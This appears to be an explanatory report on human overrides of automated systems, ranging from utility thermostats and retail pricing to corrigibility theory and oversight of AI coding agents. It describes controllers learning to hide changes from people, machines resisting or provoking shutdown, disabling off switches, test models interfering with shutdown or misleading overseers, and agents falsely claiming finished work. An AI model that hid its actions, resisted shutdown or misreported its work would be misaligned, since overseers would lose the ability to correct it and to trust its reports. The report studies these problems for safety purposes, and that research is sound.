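The controllers didn't learn much about what people wanted. They followed a new setpoint for four hours and then returned to the schedule, so someone whose preferences had changed still had to reprogram the thermostat. The controllers also couldn't learn to hide a change, because the simulated people responded only to the temperature and the time of day. Unlike real people, the simulated people never got so used to the controller that they stopped paying attention.

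Kaspar and colleagues considered adding a penalty for each override but decided against it, partly because it might have made the heating less stable. In one simulated house, the temperature fell below 16°C and the occupant raised the setpoint several times, eventually to 22°C. By the time the house reached 22°C, the override had lapsed and the setpoint was back below 20°C. The controller then received a penalty for overheating. An extra penalty for the overrides could have made these swings worse.

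### Different changes for different people

A utility could also use past overrides to choose a different setpoint offset for each household. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* used more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict how this would affect overrides and electricity savings. The researchers didn't try the personalised offsets in people's homes.

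Personalised offsets could reduce overrides, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of the households are sensitive, and 5% of them override a 2°F change, 20% a 4°F change and 40% a 6°F change. For the other half, the figures are 2%, 5% and 10%. If the utility moves every setpoint by 4°F, 12.5% of households override. If it moves the sensitive households by 2°F and the others by 6°F, the average change is still 4°F, but only 7.5% override.

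Some people who seem tolerant may not know how to override the controller. The utility could then give the largest changes to the people least able to refuse them. If they still don't override, the controller may raise its estimate of how much change they will accept.

Asking people directly avoids some of this problem. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* describes Comfy, a product for shared offices that sets the temperature using occupants' votes instead of a formula for how warm people feel. People can vote before they are uncomfortable enough to override the thermostat, although those who never vote are still hard to interpret.

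### Two ways to get fewer overrides

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* describes "anticipating and reducing overrides" as critical to the success of a utility's program. A utility can reduce overrides either by serving people better, with smaller changes or changes at more convenient times, or by making changes harder to notice or undo.

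A controller can meet a target of few overrides by giving people less to object to, or by making them less likely to notice a change or act on an objection. In the invented Program A described earlier, the override rate was 12.6%. Halving the share of households that object would lower it to 6.3%, and so would halving the share that notice the change or the share of objectors that act.

A controller may also score higher by hiding a change than by improving it. Suppose its score is the number of kilowatts it saves across 100 homes, minus five for every override. The figures in this table are invented.

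| What the controller does | Power saved | Overrides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the setpoint by 4°F at once | 80 kW | 12 | 20 |
| Raises it by 3°F | 60 kW | 6 | 30 |
| Raises it by 4°F in small steps, without a notification | 80 kW | 6 | 50 |

A learning controller that tried all three would settle on the hidden change because that action has the highest score. It would get there by trial and error, without needing any concept of hiding or intention to deceive.

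This could happen even with the simple Quebec rule. When the room is at 19°C, an Average household has a 15% chance of turning up the heat in an evening hour, but only 3% at night. A controller penalized for overrides might therefore learn to let the house get cold mainly while people sleep. That could suit people who like a cool bedroom, but others might leave the heat alone only because they are asleep.

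Small steps could also be a real improvement, since people may react more to a sudden change than to a warm room. One way to test this is to notify a random half of the households about each change. If many more of those households override than the others, the small steps had been preventing overrides because people didn't notice them.

The building studies don't report any deployed controller that learned to hide its changes or make them harder to undo. People have designed such controls, though, including the old radio switches and Xcel Energy's lockout in Colorado. The lack of a learned case is somewhat reassuring, but an ordinary override log wouldn't reveal one, because people rarely override either hidden changes or welcome ones.

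Dropping the penalty for overrides wouldn't fully solve the problem. A controller that earns points only for saving electricity still loses points when someone overrides it, so it benefits if people override less. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) generalises this argument to AI systems that treat their goals as settled. Even a system whose goal is human welfare could benefit from making an override less likely, because it can do that without harming anyone. People might then keep the formal power to override but never use it. Clark's argument concerns idealised systems, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about how well it describes real ones.

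### Why penalties and compensation fall short

Designers could add a penalty for hiding changes. Soares and colleagues doubted that such penalties would be enough for a very capable system, because it would still gain from misleading its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. For example, a thermostat controller with a penalty for unannounced changes of 1°F or more might make many changes of 0.9°F. Soares and colleagues wanted systems that have no incentive to mislead people.

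Their main example was a machine with a shutdown button. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, so by default it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Designers could reward the machine for being shut down, but the reward would have to be the right size. If the machine gets 10 for continuing to run and 2 for being shut down, it gains by preventing a press. If it gets 15 for being shut down, it gains by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

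Utility indifference, a method that Soares and colleagues examined, compensates the machine for a button press with the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The machine then has no reason to give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. But the method has two serious flaws.

The machine also won't keep the button working if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. For instance, if it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't go to any trouble to make that machinery stop when someone presses the button.

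The method can also reward the machine for pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads. The compensation after tails is therefore 10, so the machine values the toss with the arm at 10 instead of 5.

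Soares and colleagues concluded that they had no complete solution. They also considered making the machine uncertain about its goal, but doubted that this would be enough. For example, a machine whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

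A system that repeatedly loses rewards when people interrupt it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button they use to interrupt it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning methods that wouldn't lead to this, which they called safely interruptible.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes safe interruptibility as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. After enough training, the system should behave as well as if nobody had interrupted it.

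Suppose a thermostat controller can call an event at 4 p.m., which is worth 10 if nobody interferes, or at 2 p.m., which is worth 7 because the grid needs it less. People override half of the 4 p.m. events, and those events are worth nothing. Nobody is home to override the 2 p.m. events. A controller that learns from average outcomes will value the 4 p.m. event at 5 and switch to 2 p.m. A safely interruptible controller will still value the 4 p.m. event at 10, so it gains nothing by avoiding people who might override.

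The effect of overrides depends on how the controller's learning method estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a common method, assumes that the best available action will come next, even when a person interrupts and a different action follows. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions affect its estimates. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change. Their proofs require some limits on how often people can interrupt.

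However, a building controller that ignores overrides may miss useful information, for example that people dislike a warm house at 4 p.m. People would have to give it that information in some other way, such as by changing their schedule.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and treats an interruption as useful information. The game has one person and one robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

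Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always recognises and stops a bad action, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot should therefore wait, even though the action is probably good by its estimate.

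Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the right choice, waiting for the person to decide is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. In that case, waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But if the robot is certain what the person wants, it gains nothing from waiting, and any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason not to wait.

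The result also depends on the person's choice being related to whether the action is good. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action from a press.

Deferring to a person is not always sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the child can't judge the car's driving.

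Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that is completely uncertain about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. The robot performs best when its uncertainty matches the information it has, and extra uncertainty hurts performance more when there are more actions to choose from.

### What if people miss mistakes?

This extension of the game uses the same numbers but isn't from the original paper. Suppose people stop a share q of the bad actions and wrongly stop a share r of the good ones. Waiting is then worth

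9(1 − r) − 5(1 − q)

because good actions contribute 9 on average if nobody stops them, and bad ones take away 5. Acting immediately is still worth 4.

| People overseeing the machine | q | r | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 9 | Wait |
| Miss most bad actions | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.55 | Wait |
| Stop good and bad actions equally often | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.80 | Act |
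| Never stop anything | 0 | 0 | 4 | No difference |
| Stop nearly all bad actions and most good ones | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3.35 | Act |

Waiting is better only if 5q is greater than 9r, so people must stop bad actions at more than 1.8 times the rate at which they stop good ones. If they stop 5% of good actions, they must stop more than 9% of bad ones. People can fail this test by being inattentive or too cautious. If they approve everything, waiting makes no difference, and even a small drawback to waiting would make acting alone the better choice.

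The ordinary override rate doesn't show whether people pass the test. The invented Programs A and B had the same rate, but people would override a serious mistake in about 25% of homes in Program A and 90% in Program B. Suppose we count every ordinary override as wrongly stopping a good action, which is unfair to people who were uncomfortable. Waiting is then worth about 7.4 in Program B but only about 4.1 in Program A, where a machine would have almost no reason to wait.

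Hidden changes therefore cause another problem. If a controller makes its changes harder to notice, people catch fewer of its mistakes, so there is less reason for it to wait for their judgment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did model imperfect people, but they assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By their formula, someone who wrongly stops 27% of the actions worth +10 would wrongly allow fewer than 1% of those worth −50. That may describe people who are paying attention, but someone who is asleep or has stopped checking can miss a disaster as easily as a minor problem.

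*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and allows any pattern of human mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) is closer to the extension above, because the human in its model acts rationally only with some probability. The robot has to weigh its own judgment against the chance that the person will choose well.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch when it and the person have different information, even if the person reasons perfectly. Suppose unusual-looking actions are bad on average, so a sensible person always stops them. If the machine can detect that a particular one is safe, it does better by going ahead without asking. The machine may well be right in that case, but a machine that was wrong about having better information would also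 go ahead.

### Deference that doesn't depend on good oversight

Some researchers want a machine to let people stop it even when its own calculations favor continuing, mainly because those calculations may be wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can defeat the off-switch result. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the designers have made a sign error, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever people tell it. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine could gain in a single round.

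Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because the faulty machine calculates that people are making a mistake and ignores them. If it must always obey the command, people can first ask for the safe action and then shut it down if it takes the risky one. The average result is then +0.9.

Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. California's thermostat standard is similar in that the person's setting has to take effect even if the utility's software predicts that the person will regret it.

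A reliable module isn't enough if the machine can avoid the situations where the module works. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty machine must obey a shutdown command, so it takes a route on which nobody can give one. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and ideally it should have a small incentive to keep it.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses between acting and asking for oversight, and it learns from its rewards during training when asking is worthwhile. It doesn't have to start out uncertain about what people want. But its deference still depends on the rewards, so this approach doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Carey wants.

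A machine that always defers to people gives up some value, but it may avoid larger losses. Suppose people catch half of the bad actions and wrongly stop 30% of the good ones. In the extended off-switch game, if the machine estimates that 10% of its actions are bad, waiting is worth 3.8 and acting is worth 4, so it acts. If 30% are actually bad, acting without waiting is worth −8 and waiting is worth −2.6. Always waiting would have given up 0.2 by the machine's own estimate and reduced the loss by 5.4.

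This argument depends on people being somewhat better than chance at telling good actions from bad ones. Someone still has to decide who can use the switch, because a car that always obeyed its passenger would obey a toddler.

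## How do people use stop and approval controls on AI systems?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, approve 97% of the actions it asks permission to take. As they gain experience, more of them let it act without asking and interrupt it when they want something changed. They may be giving up less oversight than it seems, because requiring approval for each action doesn't reliably catch mistakes. In a test with 1,053 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

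### The controls

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may read dozens of files, change a few and run the program's tests. The developer can step in at several points.

| Control | When the person uses it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the action | The agent waits |
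| Approving in advance | Before the task | The agent asks about each action |
| Interrupting | During the task | The agent continues |
| Undoing | After the action | The change stays |
| Shutting down | At any time | The agent continues |

Users can approve actions in advance with a narrow rule, such as letting an agent run tests without asking, or with a setting that turns off every permission prompt. Shutting an agent down prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

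When a utility adjusts customers' thermostats, the change goes ahead unless someone objects, so overriding it is most like interrupting an agent. With an approval prompt, the agent doesn't act until someone agrees, which protects people who don't answer but not people who click "approve" out of habit.

Some products combine these controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computations. The platform has three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent can edit the user's project folders freely but needs permission to change other files or submit a computing job. At "autopilot", it never asks for permission. The "approve" setting requires permission for changes outside the project folders partly because the agent could otherwise alter the settings that limit what it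 may do.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops working. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

| Behavior | Unit counted | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent act without any approval | Sessions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
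| Interrupting the agent | Turns | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, at the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) unless the user changed the settings. Some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to change the settings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. It also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

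People who approve 97% of prompts may still be reviewing them carefully. If one prompt in 100 is for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, so many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety.

Anthropic thinks that frequent permission prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The Dutch office workers who turned off the automatic control of their blinds may also have been escaping a repeated annoyance. But they gained control of the blinds, while developers who switch off permission prompts give control to the agent.

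Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, an automated checker reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The earlier usage figures describe people who had to choose to skip approvals. People who skip them under the new default may just have left the setting unchanged, so skipping no longer shows that they trust the agent.

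### Have people moved from approving to watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people oversee the agent. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can reject a bad one, while people who let the agent run have to watch it and step in.

This is plausible, but the published figures for auto-approval and interruptions are separate averages at each level of experience, so they don't show whether the same people skip approvals and interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how they supervised the agent.

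People often interrupt AI agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of cases. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

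People who switch to full auto-approval give up rejecting individual actions, and they may also not interrupt often enough to make up for it. Suppose each turn includes four permission prompts and a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. The user then rejects at least one action in about 11% of turns and, if they also interrupt 5% of turns, steps in during about 16%. If they switch to full auto-approval and interrupt 9% of turns, they step in less often than before. This is a loss only if some of the missing rejections would have stopped something harmful.

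People may also step in less often because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Many corrections come after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. An AI model did the labelling, and these early adopters may be unusually demanding, but counting only interruptions would miss most of their corrections.

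They also discarded much of its work. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the saved versions of the projects. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, the figure was 65.0%, which Baumann and colleagues say could reflect better work or less scrutiny. Code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months, so more code now depends on whatever checking people still do.

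*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that casts more doubt on the idea that watching makes up for fewer approvals. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

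Even careful code review can't replace approval of an agent's actions, because some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent sends a password to an outside website, the finished program may still look fine. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have trouble discovering such an action afterwards.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and developers who know about incidents may differ in other ways. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without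 much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

People also seem to oversee AI agents less as tasks get harder. For agents that other companies built through Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's AI estimated these figures from the records and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

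Agents can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, so it doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic tested manual approval on 1,053 paid testers working in a practice environment. Partway through the session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful, but the testers didn't know that the study was measuring how they responded. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

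| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), which is hardly better than the checker alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they were also rejecting about 3% of harmless commands, as the usage data might suggest, their later answers barely distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. In the off-switch game, a machine gains little by waiting for a decision from someone whose answers are so uninformative.

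The test probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no valuable files to lose and may have assumed the environment was safe. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for its new default. It reports a similar pattern in real use, where 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, this comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

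The checker's 89% doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A command can be generally harmless but unwanted by a particular user. The user may recognise such a command when the checker can't, which is a reason to keep people involved even if they are poor at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

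### When managers override prices

Researchers can more easily measure whether overrides improve results in retail, where they can block some overrides and compare profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that the tool has less sales history for newer products.

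A more recent study, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), used two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm there sets prices, and managers can override it by choosing a bigger discount. The researchers blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers, who therefore didn't change how they worked.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the business risk, it included only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts rated worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. Profit presumably rose so much because the discounted products had been earning very little.

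The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. For products that managers had tried to override, blocking raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no statistically significant effect on profit. Blocking the half of overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the other half appeared to raise profit, but that result could be due to chance.

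Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. They also choose a single discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different price in each. Both could partly explain why some overrides help and others hurt. Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount meant to clear stock that would otherwise sell for even less later.

Huelden and colleagues suggest blocking only the overrides that the forecasts rate poorly. That makes sense for discounts, where a wrongly blocked override costs some profit. It would be a bad way to run an AI system's stop button, because a system with faulty forecasts could also misjudge people's attempts to stop it.

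Preventing rare disasters is one of the main reasons to keep an override, but neither retail study was designed to measure how well people do this. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million and another failure that priced thousands of products at one penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose bad overrides cost a shop £200 a day, but once every two years someone catches an error that would have cost £200,000. Over two years, the overrides cost £146,000 and save £200,000, but a 15-day experiment has only about a 2% chance of including the day someone catches the error.

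### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review's examples of these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ordinary software development isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so a typical coding agent probably falls outside the rule.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

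- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to take, or both. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

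These requirements cover many of the steps from noticing a problem to stopping it, without requiring approval of every action. Anthropic argues against requiring such constant approval because it may add work without making anyone safer. But enabling people to oversee a system doesn't ensure that they do it well. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness of risk may not be enough to make people check more carefully. A company could test its overseers by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but regulators might want one as evidence of effective oversight.

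Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone systems in the uses listed above from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14.

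### How far the comparison with thermostats holds

The thermostat and office studies help explain how people respond to defaults and repeated annoyances, and why a high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that people agree. They are much less useful for understanding whether people will catch a serious mistake.

People are likely to miss more of an AI agent's mistakes than a thermostat's. A person in a hot room feels the problem without checking anything, but a developer may not notice when an agent deletes the wrong file or leaks a password. Some agent failures are obvious, such as a program that won't start. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

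People using AI agents also have less time to step in than the households in the Ontario experiment, whose houses took about three hours to become uncomfortable. In the SWE-chat data, agents took about nine actions for every message from a user, and a single command can do its damage immediately. Interrupting works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it can't undo a command that has already deleted a database, so a person has to stop that kind of action before it runs.

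The person with the thermostat usually suffers if the house gets too hot, but a developer's mistake may mainly harm other people, such as customers whose data leak. That could make developers more careful, because they feel responsible, or less careful, because they aren't the ones harmed. In the survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This may be because they work under more pressure or use agents more.

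Most of what agents currently do can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. This percentage is a poor guide to the risk, because one irreversible action can do more harm than thousands of reversible ones. A reversible action may also cause lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

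Judging an agent's work can take expertise, unlike noticing that you are too warm. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. This may also get harder for developers who rarely write code themselves, although the studies of pilots and doctors don't clearly show how much skill people lose.

In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or misled the people overseeing them. An ordinary thermostat does neither, so records of household overrides provide no evidence about how well people would handle an AI system that did these things outside a test.
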